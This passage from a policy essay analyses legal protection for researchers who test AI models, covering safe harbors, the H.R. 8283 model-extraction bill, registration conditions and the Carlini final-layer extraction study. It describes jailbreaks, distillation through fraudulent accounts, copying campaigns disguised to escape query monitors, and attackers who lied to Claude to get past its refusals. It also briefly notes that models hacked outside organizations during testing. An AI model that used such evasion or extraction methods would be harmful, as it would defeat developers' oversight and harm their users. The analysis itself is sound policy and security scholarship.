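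The protection covers only evaluators whom the developer has selected. Signatories must publish their selection criteria, which makes favoritism easier to spot, but a researcher who tests a model without applying gets no protection from this part of the code. The limit on delay also does not apply where publication would materially increase the risk. The chapter does not specify who decides whether it would, and a developer that decided for itself could keep a serious finding unpublished for a long time.

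None of the evaluators' conditions mentions copying the model, even though they may receive full reasoning and lightly safeguarded versions, which are especially useful for distillation. The developer can choose evaluators carefully and limit their access with security measures. It could probably also sue an evaluator who trained a competing model, since the ban on retaliation covers only testing and publication. (The code does protect evaluators from the reverse problem, because signatories may not train their own models on the test material without permission.)

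The table combines the code with the developers' own policies. Entries marked 2024 come from the survey by Longpre and colleagues, and the companies may have changed those terms since. A dash marks a point the survey did not address.

| Developer | Protected or accepted topics | Prior approval | Confidentiality | Limits on publication | Extraction and training on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
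| OpenAI | Security and listed safety risks; jailbreaks in private programs; systemic risks under the EU code | Application for safety programs; selection under the code | Nondisclosure agreement in the biology program; user data under the code | Usually up to 30 business days under the code; the biology agreement may add more | Accepts reports of leaked reasoning; code's conditions silent on copying |
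| Anthropic | Traditional security (2024); systemic risks under the code | Selection under the code | User data under the code | Usually up to 30 business days under the code | Outside the security safe harbor (2024); code's conditions silent |
| Google | No safe harbor for model research (2024); systemic risks under the code | Selection under the code | User data under the code | Usually up to 30 business days under the code | No safe harbor (2024); code's conditions silent |
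| Meta | Security and privacy flaws in Llama 2 (2024) | None to test downloaded weights (2024) | — | Meta alone judges good faith (2024) | Covers extraction of training data from Llama 2 (2024) |
| xAI | Systemic risks under the code | Selection under the code | User data under the code | Usually up to 30 business days under the code | Code's conditions silent |

Meta's entry on extraction concerns text that Llama 2 had memorized, not copying the model. Nothing in the table clearly exempts researchers from developers' usual ban on using outputs to build competing products. The table lists few promises that would help researchers outside the selected groups study jailbreaks or bias in a hosted model.

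### Why a pledge binds only its maker

A company can waive breaches of its own terms of service and authorize access to its own computers, but it cannot do either on behalf of another company. HackerOne's text explicitly covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

This is a problem for AI research because one product often combines several companies' systems. Suppose an airline builds a customer service agent on an OpenAI model and adopts HackerOne's safe harbor. A tester who jailbreaks the agent has the airline's promise not to sue, but her prompts also reach OpenAI's model, and OpenAI has promised her nothing. OpenAI might suspend the airline's account if its systems flag the prompts. OpenAI's own safety program has a similar limit, requiring people who test how its agents connect to outside tools to obey the terms of the companies that run those tools.

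A study that compares developers needs a promise from each one. The researchers who got four companies' models to recite novels would have needed four promises, and one refusal could have removed a model from the comparison. The novels' publishers could still have objected to the copies, whatever the developers promised.

A company also cannot stop a prosecution, because the state decides whether to bring criminal charges. Its pledge may still help the researcher, since a prosecutor would have a harder case under a hacking law if the owner had authorized the test in writing. But the prosecutor could argue that the researcher exceeded that authorization, and some offenses do not depend on the owner's consent. Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly generating certain images can be a crime in some places, even for testing. They therefore asked companies only for protection from civil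 claims, and asked governments for clear guidelines on the rest. They say that a prosecutor's policy could provide some of that protection, but that guaranteeing it may take a statute.

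## What do bills against model extraction say about research?

A statute could give researchers protection that no single company can promise, but the main American bill against model extraction would protect only research that the developer allows. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, in the House of Representatives on April 15, 2026. It would have the US government identify foreigners who copy American AI models, publish their names and consider sanctions against them. It also targets foreign suppliers of accounts that get around a developer's location limits, but it would not make extraction a crime in itself or let developers sue over it. Most flaw research falls outside the bill, because the bill defines an attack as extracting a model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model.

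### What counts as an attack

The bill applies to "closed-source" models owned by a "United States person". The owner of a closed-source model keeps its weights private and lets customers use it only under terms of service, through an API or a similar interface. Testing a downloaded copy of Llama 2 therefore could not be an attack under the bill.

A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorized extraction of a model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". Whoever queries the model must also do at least one of the following: get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits; use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials; or violate terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

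The access controls in H.R. 8283 can be "technical, contractual, or other". This is broader than section 1201 of the copyright statute as the Register of Copyrights read it in 2024, when she concluded that jailbreaks do not circumvent access controls. Under H.R. 8283, a term of service might itself be the access control. If so, breaking a term unrelated to training, such as a ban on jailbreaks, could satisfy the bill's rule-breaking element.

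The definition fits weight exfiltration poorly. The bill's opening statement of policy lists weights among the things that foreigners acquire through extraction attacks, but the definition refers to "querying", which does not produce the weights file. Someone who broke into a server and copied the file would violate other laws but might not meet this definition.

### How officials could infer a purpose

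Officials could infer a person's purpose in querying the model from all the circumstances, without direct proof of what the person had planned. These circumstances include the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries, a concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match between the queries and another model's development schedule.

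A safety study could match most of that list. Its prompts are numerous and similar, and they may all concern one dangerous capability. Several students may share the work through their own accounts. A university laboratory that trains models will often be developing one at the time.

The list in H.R. 8283 includes nothing that would indicate research, such as a test plan filed in advance or a published failure rate. The list is not exhaustive, so officials could consider such evidence, but the bill does not require them to. By contrast, the Justice Department's policy on hacking prosecutions treats a prompt report to the developer as evidence of good faith. H.R. 8283 also sets no standard of proof, so it is unclear how sure officials would have to be.

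### The exclusion

The bill excludes model training that complies with the developer's terms, falls within a "permitted exception" or has the owner's express authorization. It does not require notice, a report or a waiting period. A researcher whose work would break the terms needs express authorization unless an exception applies, and the developer can refuse by not replying.

The bill does not define "permitted exception," the only phrase that might let researchers proceed without the developer's consent. It may mean an exception in the developer's own policies, for example through adopting HackerOne's safe harbor, which might cover a small copy made for research. But the developer would still decide whether to offer the exception. The phrase may instead include exceptions in other laws, such as fair use in copyright. This reading would help independent researchers more, but they could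 not rely on it until an official or a court had accepted it.

The exclusion may also add little to the definition, which already requires an attack to be "unauthorized". Training that the owner had expressly approved would probably fall outside the bill without the exclusion.

### A university team that breaks a term

Suppose a team at a Swiss university finds that a closed American model drops its safeguards in long conversations. The team cannot see inside the model, so it saves 50,000 of the model's answers, trains a small copy on them and looks for the cause in the copy. It never sells the copy or lets anyone else use it.

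Building the copy probably meets the first two elements of the definition. The bill sets no minimum for how much capability somebody must extract, and training another model counts even if the purpose is scientific. The team has broken a relevant rule if the developer's terms forbid all training on outputs. If the terms forbid only competing products, a copy that stays in the laboratory may not violate them, though the team could still have broken a rule if it used jailbreaks to collect some of the answers.

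The table applies the same reasoning to other projects by a foreign team.

| Project | Is it for another model? | Does it break a relevant rule? | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count failed refusals through one honest account | No | Perhaps, if the terms ban jailbreaks | No |
| Finish the count under a false name after a suspension | No | Yes, false credentials | No, but officials might infer a different purpose |
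| Train a small copy to study a flaw; terms ban all training on outputs | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Train the same copy; terms ban only competing products | Yes | Perhaps not | Probably not, unless the team used jailbreaks or false credentials |
| Use the model's refusals to make an open-weight model safer; terms ban all training on outputs | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Train a small copy with the owner's written permission | Yes | No | No |

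Switzerland's friendly relations with the United States would not exempt the team, because the bill's definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person or organization, wherever located, that conducts or attempts an extraction attack. The bill also names China and Russia as countries of concern and allows officials to designate others.

The team could then appear for up to five years on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", which may name individuals as well as organizations. A committee of officials could vote to add the university to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed parties. The president could also freeze the university's property in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing with it. An American co-author who then kept sharing a grant with the team could face penalties for violating the sanctions.

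The bill has no procedure for a listed researcher to see the evidence or appeal. It also bars officials from publishing a developer's confidential information in the list without the developer's permission, so the researcher might never learn which queries led to the accusation.

That outcome is unlikely for a small academic project. Sanctions would be discretionary, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to subject very few additional people and organizations to penalties (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). But a cautious university lawyer would probably tell the team to get permission or study an open-weight model instead. Notifying the developer and publishing the results would not qualify the project for the exclusion.

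An American team could do the same work without risk of being listed, because an entity of concern must be foreign. But the bill does not define "United States person", so the status of a foreign doctoral student at an American university is uncertain.

### The committee's version and the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on April 22, 2026, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It first adopted Huizenga's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which mostly replaces the State Department with the Commerce Department as the agency that would run the assessment and publish the list. The amendment leaves the definition of an attack, the evidence of purpose and the exclusion unchanged.

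CBO estimates that the work would require the equivalent of five full-time staff and cost $35 million through 2031. With so few staff, the government would presumably depend heavily on what developers told it. The bill would set up a confidential channel for developers to report suspected attacks. Officials would also have to examine the weaknesses of detection methods and consult academic experts, among others, on how to detect extraction. Researchers could use that consultation to explain how often safety testing looks like copying, but the consultation would not protect any particular study.

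In June Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defense authorization act through his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which contains the same definition and exclusion. Submitting the amendment did not guarantee a vote, because the House could consider only amendments listed by its Rules Committee. The House passed its defense bill in July, as the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced.

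The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a separate version. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the House bill. Democrats were still seeking changes to the defense legislation on November 12, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). There is no sign that H.R. 8283 had become law by early December, on its own or as part of the defense act.

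The House also adopted an amendment to the defense bill that could affect coordinated disclosure. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes it as barring the Defense Department from contracts with providers that give entities in countries of concern advance notice of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. If a flaw affected both American and Chinese models, an American developer might risk its defense contracts by warning its Chinese counterpart before publication.

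### The case for the bill

Supporters mainly argue that China is using distillation to avoid the cost of developing advanced models. Huizenga told the Michigan radio station WIRX that China uses theft to get around patents and limits on what companies can ship there (*Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*). The advocacy group FDD Action argues in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that distillation weakens the export controls limiting China's supply of advanced chips, because a company that distills an American model needs less computing power of its own. Ideally, sanctions would make copying cost more than it saves.

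In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) argues that slowing foreign copying would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. Her concern follows incidents in which American models hacked outside organizations during testing. This is a reasonable argument for deterring large-scale copying, but it doesn't justify deterring foreign researchers who copy a model on a small scale to study its flaws, since their work could help make American models safer.

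FDD Action also says that the bill protects legitimate research, by which it means distillation approved by the model's owner. Supporters could reasonably reply that any broader exclusion would encourage copyists to call themselves researchers, and that the bill doesn't restrict ordinary flaw testing. But a team whose study requires a copy of the model would still need approval from a developer that would prefer not to see its findings.

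### A definition based on account fraud

In July 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supported the bill overall but called for changes. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and may forbid harmless conduct. The federal government could therefore sanction someone for breaking a rule that a company wrote last month.

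Maldonado would instead define the offense as intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. Under that definition, the Swiss team would not commit the offense if it used one account under its own name, whatever the developer's terms said about training. Nor would someone who opened a second account under a false name to finish counting refusals, because that would be fraud without extraction. A team that committed account fraud and systematically extracted capabilities would still need an exemption.

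The narrower definition would not cover a company that distilled a model through accounts in its own name, however many outputs it collected, unless it had lied to get access. The developer could still close those accounts. This gap may be small, since large copying campaigns tend to rely on false identities. Officials would also have something more concrete to prove than a purpose inferred from query patterns.

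Maldonado also wants statutory safe harbors for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. She does not specify conditions for them, so it is unclear whether a researcher would have to register or report anything. The categories also leave gaps, since Reid Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney, was neither an academic nor a security tester. However, a university laboratory that supplied models to a company might qualify as academic even if it was copying for the company's benefit.

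She also proposes requiring the government to publish a summary of the evidence behind each name on the attackers list, because she expects most listings to rest on AI companies' reports, without independent verification. A summary would give a wrongly accused researcher evidence to respond to, and officials could still withhold classified sources. It would be more useful if the bill also gave the researcher a way to submit a response.

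### Other measures in 2026

Maldonado also mentions NSTM-4, a memorandum from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that designates foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat. Although a memorandum can set priorities for federal agencies, it cannot release a researcher from a developer's terms or create an exemption from a statute.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill, would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that supports open models. The reported provisions include no safe harbor for research, but they pose a less direct risk to researchers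 than H.R. 8283 does because the guidance would be voluntary.

NIST's definition could still matter a good deal to testers. If developers followed guidance to suspend any account that sent thousands of similar prompts, they would cut off safety researchers too. Guidance that described how testing differs from copying would give developers a standard reason to leave researchers' accounts open. The bill would also create a roundtable on using AI for cyber defense, and one sponsor, Pat Harrigan, wants independent security experts to take part. But the roundtable would cover defensive standards for critical infrastructure and other industries, not access for researchers.

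Another proposal would help developers share information about suspected extraction. In June 2026 Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, submitted his own *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would exempt good-faith exchanges about certain AI security risks from antitrust law. The risks include systematic querying to distill a model, if it benefits a hostile country or could contribute to serious harm such as a weapons attack. Universities and outside evaluators could also use the exemption, because it covers any two or more non-federal organizations. It would protect them from antitrust claims, but not from account suspensions or lawsuits over the testing itself.

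Sharing could also make a mistaken suspicion more harmful. If one developer mistook a tester for someone copying its model and told the others, each might close her accounts, ending any study that compared their models. The information-sharing exemption in Latta's text does not cover boycotts, but developers could still act separately on the same tip. The text also does not require anyone to notify the person under suspicion.

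The notice condition in the Latta bill applies to developers. Companies that wanted to coordinate a delay or limit on the release, training or testing of AI would first have to notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. They would not need approval, but either office could ask a court to stop them. The government would keep the notices secret, so outside researchers might not know that developers had agreed to restrict testing.

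## Can notice and disclosure rules tell a researcher from an extractor?

H.R. 8283 would let officials infer people's purpose from the pattern of their queries, whereas a notice condition would have people state their purpose themselves. Lawmakers worry about extractors who query a model to build their own, and a notice condition would keep them out only if they were unwilling to make the same statement as researchers. Economists call this problem screening. For example, an insurer that cannot tell careful drivers from careless ones may offer a cheaper policy with a large deductible. Careful drivers accept it because they expect few accidents, while careless drivers would rather pay more for full cover.

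A condition on a research exemption separates researchers from copyists if meeting it is worthwhile for researchers but not for copyists. Deterring copyists is hard because legal protection may be worth far more to a company copying a valuable model than to a doctoral student. If it is worth $500,000 to the company and $5,000 to the student, a $10,000 registration fee would deter the student but not the company. A useful condition therefore has to burden copyists in a way that it doesn't burden researchers.

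Registration takes everyone a few hours of paperwork. It also attaches a name to the account, which matters less to a researcher who will publish under her own name than to a copyist who needs to stay hidden. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese lab could not register honestly and keep its accounts. It could still pay a consultancy in another country to register instead. Registration also gives the developer advance notice of studies it may not welcome. Researchers then face refusals and delays, while a copyist can submit a plan that sounds harmless.

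A duty to report findings is easy for a copyist to meet. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of hosted models, including one on an automated method that finds a jailbreak in about 20 queries. Newer models may take more attempts, but a copyist who plans to send a million queries can use a few thousand of them to find a real jailbreak and report it. The report would not show what the copyist did with the other answers.

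A required wait before publication deters researchers more than extractors. A researcher who waits 90 days may lose credit to a rival or miss a thesis deadline. The wait doesn't affect an extractor who never planned to publish.

### What the copying campaigns looked like

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 each on average, but usage varied considerably. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

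Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that, in a later and larger campaign, operators affiliated with Alibaba generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, a rate many office workers could match.

The table sets these figures beside the numbers of queries that flaw research can take. The bias test is the shortlisting example described earlier.

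| Activity | Queries |
|---|---|
| Identify which model version an application uses | 8 |
| Find one jailbreak with an automated method | About 20 |
| Average account in the DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns | About 670 |
| Average account in the Alibaba campaign | About 1,150 |
| Get GPT-4.1 to recite the first chapter of a novel | 5,179 |
| Detect a small bias in shortlisting | About 20,000 |
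| DeepSeek's whole campaign | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot's whole campaign | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax's whole campaign | Over 13 million |

A limit on each account's queries would therefore hinder researchers more than extractors. If a developer had capped every account at 300 exchanges, the three labs would have needed about 53,000 accounts instead of 24,000. That would have been a nuisance but probably manageable, since Anthropic found a single proxy service, which resells access to Claude, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A researcher with one legitimate account could not finish the bias test at all.

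Total volume separates the groups better, although DeepSeek's entire campaign was only seven or eight times the size of the bias test. Volume is also a poor measure of how much a copyist gains. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek sent far fewer queries than the other two labs, yet makes some of China's most powerful models.

To see total volume, a developer has to work out which accounts belong together. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether queries alone are enough to do this by hiding 50 copying accounts among real users of a chatbot. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts acting together caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. But the copying accounts made up at least 14 percent of the accounts monitored,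 which is unrealistically high for a large developer. When they made up 2.5 percent or less, no detector was reliable.

The same monitor could not distinguish honest evaluation from copying. When Khilar simulated a benign group running a standard set of math questions from 3 or 10 accounts, the group set off the alarm in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as copying did. Registration could help a research team, because a developer that knew which accounts belonged to the study could discount the alarm, but a copyist who registered would benefit in the same way.

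Monitoring does create a burden, mostly for copyists. In Khilar's tests, campaigns disguised well enough to escape every detector gave a small model at most 42 percent of the improvement from an undisguised campaign. Developers also have other technical defenses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. If that reduction lasts, it will limit copying more than a condition on a research exemption could, and lawmakers will have less reason to impose one on researchers.

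### Do copyists pose as researchers?

The three labs in Anthropic's February account used false accounts and proxy services to hide who they were, and there is no sign that they claimed to be doing safety research when Anthropic identified them. The worry about sham research assumes instead that copyists would come forward and claim an exemption. Moonshot apparently continued to hide its activity. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, quotes the White House official Michael Kratsios as saying that the company had built an internal platform for switching quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew.

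This is only weak evidence about what copyists would do under a new law, because the labs had no exemption to claim. If a statute offered one, some might try to claim it. The people involved could write a convincing research plan, since Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the lab and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff.

Some of the extractors' prompts could have come from a researcher. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and to produce censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks the first request generated training data and the second probably helped DeepSeek teach its models to avoid forbidden topics. But a researcher studying whether models explain themselves honestly, or how they handle censorship, might send similar prompts.

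The best evidence that copyists pose as researchers is Anthropic's remark, mentioned earlier, that security research programs are among the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic gives no number, and its list also includes educational accounts and startups, so research may be one of several convenient labels.

Anthropic also describes an espionage campaign that used sham research. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was taking part in defensive testing. They wanted to break into other organizations, not to copy Claude, and they lied to the model rather than to Anthropic's staff. The case shows that research is an obvious pretext to try. A registration rule would not have stopped these attackers, because they only needed to get past the model's refusals.

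There appears to be no public case of anyone registering a study, reporting a flaw or invoking a legal safe harbor as cover for copying a model. Few such protections have existed, so the absence of cases isn't very reassuring, but lawmakers who add a condition to prevent this are doing so without a known example.

### What a dated record can do

The best argument for making protection depend on registering before the first query is that copyists couldn't gain protection by claiming to be researchers only after they were caught. Without that rule, someone found with 400,000 saved answers could say for the first time that the answers came from a safety study.

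A dated plan also gives a court something to compare with the account's traffic. If the plan describes 20,000 questions about hiring and the account sent 400,000 programming tasks, the developer can point to the mismatch without proving how the answers were used. This works only if the plan has to state topics and approximate numbers, since a copyist would otherwise register a general study of model behavior. A researcher accused of copying could also use her plan to show that she had described the same test months earlier.

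Finally, registration can make filing a false research plan punishable. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, so a copyist who filed a sham plan with one would risk prosecution even if nobody could prove illegal copying. The risk is lower if the sham plan goes only to a private developer.

Whether these advantages outweigh the harm to honest researchers who lose protection depends on how many of each group register. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 researchers and 100 copyists would all claim an unconditional exemption if a developer accused them. A statute then requires registration. Thirty copyists file sham plans and keep their protection, and the other 70 lose it. Some researchers also lose protection, perhaps because they never heard of the rule or because they stumbled on a flaw before they had a study to register. Suppose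 too that the good done by denying protection to one copyist equals the harm done by leaving three researchers unprotected.

| Researchers who register | Researchers who lose protection | Copyists denied protection | Copyists who keep it | Net benefit, in researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 70 | 30 | +165 |
| 80% | 180 | 70 | 30 | +30 |
| 70% | 270 | 70 | 30 | −60 |

The condition does more harm than good if fewer than about 77 percent of researchers register. The result is sensitive to that share because researchers outnumber copyists nine to one, so each percentage point drop in registration means nine more unregistered researchers. A statute could raise the share by accepting registrations for a few weeks after the first query, but that would give copyists time to prepare an excuse.

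The table probably makes registration look better than it is. Losing protection matters only to copyists whom somebody can sue or prosecute. If that is true of only 10 of the 70, the benefit falls to the equivalent of 30 researchers, and the condition does harm even when 95 percent of researchers register. The 30 copyists with sham plans may be safer than they were under the unconditional exemption, because each now has an official record to support their story. They also have protection that they would lack under a law with no exemption.

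### When extraction is the research

Some researchers extract parts of a model to find out whether extraction is possible. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. This layer turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score for every word or part of a word that could come next. The recovered parameters were nearly identical to OpenAI's, apart from a mathematical transformation that queries alone cannot resolve. The team also worked out how many numbers make up the internal representation in five OpenAI models. This number, called the width, gives a rough idea of a model's total size. They estimated that extracting the full final layer of one version of GPT-3.5 would cost about $2,000, but did not extract it, to keep the weights secure.

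By most outward signs, this research looked like a copying campaign. Recovering babbage's final layer took up to 40 million queries, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together (though each query was tiny, and the whole set cost $12). The queries were systematic, which is one of the signs of purpose in H.R. 8283. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of OpenAI, so a rule excluding rivals' employees would have excluded most of the team.

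The team's conduct set the study apart. According to their own summary, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they built a working version of the attack in November 2023 and notified every service they knew to be vulnerable in December. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting any of its models' parameters, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. Google, after a 90-day wait, and then OpenAI, on March 3, 2024, each restricted a combination of optional API features that the attack used. Anthropic had never offered one of those features, so its models were not vulnerable.

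The changes made the attack more expensive but not impossible, and they restricted features for which Carlini and colleagues list several legitimate uses. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that by 2026 major models no longer accepted the queries that made the original method work. This is about as good an outcome as coordinated disclosure can produce, but it depended on permission. Carlini's team tested only OpenAI's production models because no other developer had given advance approval.

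The secrecy achieved less, because in the same month Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently described the same weakness in *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also argued that outsiders could use such methods to hold developers to account, for example by detecting unannounced changes to a model. On this view, what a developer calls a leak may be a useful audit, and a rule that lets the developer decide what stays confidential would lose some of that value.

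Later work suggests that protecting such studies carries little risk of giving a whole model away. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated that recovering the final layer more exactly would cost about $1,000 for one of OpenAI's smallest models, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Even with the necessary data, the calculation for a model of that size might take thousands of years by known methods.

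Extracting more than the final layer looks harder still. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that the obstacle is a lack of information rather than technique, because models with different inner layers can give identical outputs. In a small artificial model, 87.5 percent of the parameters in one inner component could change without affecting its outputs. There is no general proof for full-sized models.

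Extraction can also take very few queries. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format that several commercial models use from the word probabilities returned by a single API call. A limit on query volume would not catch this. Someone who wants a competing model would gain little from knowing the number format or one layer, and would do better to train on millions of ordinary answers. A statute that treated all extraction as suspect would therefore burden the less dangerous kind along with the more dangerous.

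### Conditions on conduct

Carlini's team would have satisfied a different kind of condition, one that restricts what people do during and after a study. Such a condition could ban false accounts, ban training on the outputs, or require that the outputs be deleted.

A ban on false accounts is a good screen because an honest tester can comply with little difficulty, while a copyist who relies on proxy networks would have to abandon the method. All of the roughly 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report were fraudulent, so this condition alone would have denied protection to all three labs. A developer can also look for breaches while the queries are arriving, by checking for shared payment methods and examining other account records. Sokhansanj wants policy to focus on such conduct instead of treating a model's outputs as property, and the law already supports him to some extent. In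 *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court upheld hacking convictions against people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to obtain protected records.

The ban should cover false identities, not extra accounts. A research group may reasonably spread its work over several students' accounts, and a tester may open a new account under her own name after the developer closes her old one. If the ban covered both, a developer could end a study by suspending the tester and then treat her return as fraud. But even a well-drafted ban, such as one using Maldonado's proposed definition, would miss a company that copied a model openly.

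A ban on training with the outputs would remove that company's only reason to use the exemption. Most testers would lose nothing. The ban could block a team like the Swiss one imagined earlier, which trains a small copy to find the cause of a flaw, but wording like HackerOne's, which covers only competing products, would allow that work. The ban would be hard to enforce because training happens on the copyist's own computers.

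Extraction sometimes leaves traces. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and later checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A safety study might also switch to a new model, but its timing would not line up with a product launch. Such evidence could persuade a court that someone had broken a promise not to train a competitor, but probably too late to prevent the copying.

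Requiring deletion is less useful as a screen than it sounds, because a copyist can train a model on the outputs, delete them, and honestly report that no data remain. The duty would have to cover any model trained on the data as well. Deletion also burdens researchers more than the other two conditions do because, as with Portugal's deletion rule, nobody can check the results afterwards. Carlini's team avoided part of this problem by having OpenAI confirm the results before the team destroyed the data. That worked because OpenAI cooperated and had the records to check them. A researcher whose findings the developer disputes would be unwise to delete her only evidence, so a statute requiring deletion would need to let her keep the data until the dispute was over.

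## When does a duty to notify become a developer's veto?

A developer that decides whether researchers have kept to conditions, such as a ban on false accounts, can use those conditions to stop a study it dislikes. A duty to notify carries a similar risk because small changes in wording can turn it into a duty to obtain consent. The table gives invented wording for seven ways a developer could gain this control over a study.

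| How the developer gains control | Wording that allows it | Wording that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing openly | The law protects testing "with the developer's authorization" | It protects testing "after notice to the developer, whose consent is not required" |
| Not replying | Testing may begin "once the developer acknowledges the notice" | Testing may begin "five working days after the researcher sends the notice" |
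| Narrowing the scope | Protection covers "systems and topics listed by the developer" | It covers "any flaw in a model offered to the public", except where the test itself would endanger others |
| Imposing confidentiality | The researcher keeps "all information about the test" secret | She keeps secret only personal data and attack details, and may say that the developer removed something |
| Asking repeatedly for more time | Publication waits "until a fix is available" | Publication may go ahead "90 days after the report", and only a third party can extend this, once |
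| Suspending the account | The developer may suspend "on suspicion of a breach" | It may suspend testing described in the notice only "on stated evidence of misuse", with a quick independent review |
| Changing the model before the test | The notice must include "the prompts and the date of the test" | The notice gives the account, subject and expected volume, and the developer keeps the tested version available |

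A provision that lets a developer openly refuse is easy to spot in a draft law. Section 1201(j) and H.R. 8283 both allow refusal by requiring the owner's authorization. A required acknowledgment looks more like paperwork, and withholding one carries less risk for the developer than refusing openly, because a researcher can publish a refusal and criticize the reasons for it, whereas an unanswered email may just be an oversight.

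The veto will often be unintended, because many AI vendors have no channel for reports. If a researcher wanted to compare four vendors picked at random from those that Piao, Li and Woods examined, the chance that all four had a channel would be about 17 percent. The largest developers are easier to reach, but a single one that doesn't answer could still hold up the whole study. The law can avoid this by letting the test begin a fixed number of days after the notice, provided that it also specifies where to send the notice if the developer has no address for it.

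Researchers can still give notice when a developer's disclosure program has a narrow scope, but the notice is less useful. OpenAI's public safety bounty, for example, excludes jailbreaks. Some exclusions are reasonable, such as a ban on tests that would slow the service for other customers. A statute could therefore let developers exclude tests because of the harm they would do, but not topics because the results might be embarrassing.

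### Notice and the threat of a lawsuit

Notifying a company can be risky for a researcher because the company can then threaten to sue. In a 2016 survey organized through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), 60 percent of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a vulnerability. Still, 92 percent said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Only 15 percent expected payment for a report, while 70 percent expected regular communication about the bug.

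Fear of lawsuits evidently didn't stop most of these researchers from reporting. But they volunteered for the survey, and people who had given up on vendors may have been less likely to take part. The survey also predates the Justice Department's 2022 policy, which reduced the risk of prosecution but not of lawsuits. A law that required notice without protecting the person who gave it would probably deter some researchers from reporting.

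A dispute over car keys shows how a company can use the time between notice and publication. In 2012 three academics, Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege, found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip system that stops many cars from starting without the right key. They warned the chip's manufacturer that November and planned to present a paper the following August. In June 2013 Volkswagen, which used the system, obtained an interim injunction from the High Court in London that stopped them from publishing the details. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

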